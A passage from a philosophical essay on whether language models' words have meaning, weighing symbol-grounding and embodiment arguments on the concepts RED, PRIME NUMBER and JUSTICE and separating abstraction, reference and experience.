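Searle, and Bender and Koller, would treat the three concepts alike. Searle argues that a program doesn't understand any of them, and Bender and Koller argue that a model that intends nothing doesn't mean anything by any word.

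The defender's case is strongest for RED. People born blind know how colours relate to one another, and Harnad can say that they learned this from descriptions whose other words they had already grounded. A text-only model has no grounded words. Giving it a camera and training it to sort objects by colour would let it pick out red things, but wouldn't show that it had the experience of seeing red. Someone who thinks this experience is part of the concept will therefore say that even a robot that succeeds at this task lacks part of the concept.

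PRIME NUMBER is different because text contains examples of numbers as well as descriptions of them. A row of seven crosses on a page is seven things, just as seven pebbles are. Seven crosses can't be split into equal groups of two or three, but six can. A model that could run programs could try such splits and see whether they worked, which comes close to the trial and error that Harnad requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is harder to apply because numbers don't cause anything, so it isn't obvious how a state in a person or a machine could carry information about them. If relations among numbers are enough for meaning in people, they could also be enough in a model.

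JUSTICE is the hardest of the three. Gomes and Shyam think that abstract words with no concrete referents show that meaning can arise through indirect reference. Harnad denies that such words are exempt from grounding, and says in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025) that every content word names a category of things that people have to treat one way and not another. For example, people protest against verdicts they think unjust and accept those they think just. A model has read about these reactions, but it has never been punished or resented a punishment.

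To find out whether resentment matters to the concept of JUSTICE, researchers could ask people and models to judge new cases, such as whether two workers deserve equal pay. If models went wrong where people rely on resentment, the feeling would be helping people apply the concept. If models judged as well as people, a defender of embodied cognition could still say that resentment is part of what JUSTICE means, but that part would make no difference to those judgements.

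### Whether a system abstracts, refers or feels

People who ask whether a model's words have meaning may be asking whether it abstracts, whether its abstractions refer to anything, or whether it has experiences. A system can do one of these without the others. The model trained on invented reports about beans would abstract, but according to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, its abstraction wouldn't refer to real beans. A newborn can feel pain without a general idea of pain.

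Most of the evidence about embodiment concerns how people abstract. Studies of brain stimulation, semantic dementia and people born blind help show which systems people need for their concepts. Researchers address the same question for models by testing them on new cases and intervening on their internal activity.

This evidence is much less informative about reference. Activity in the foot area of the motor cortex may help someone understand "kick", but it doesn't explain why the word refers to kicking. The evidence from blind people is more relevant, because they can talk about red things and be right or wrong about them. People can therefore learn through language to refer to a property they lack the sense to perceive.

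None of the embodiment studies tests whether a machine has experiences. Harnad suspects that cognition may require sentience, but he says he cannot explain sentience.

Some of the dispute would remain even if we knew the answers to all three questions. Suppose two people agree that a model compares new amounts correctly, that its training text came from people who had handled real beans, and that it feels nothing. One says the model means something by "more", and the other says it doesn't. If they expect the same results from every test, no experiment can settle their disagreement. They are like two people who agree that a friend has listened to a whole audiobook but disagree about whether he has read the book.

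A definition can still suit one purpose better than another. A robot has to pick out red things to fetch a red cup, so Harnad's requirement makes sense there. Someone who asks a model for the next prime after 89 only needs it to answer 97.

A defender can define meaning so that it requires a body, just as one could reserve the word "concept" for Barsalou's simulators. But that definition wouldn't settle whether a person and a robot with fins could both have the concept MORE THAN.
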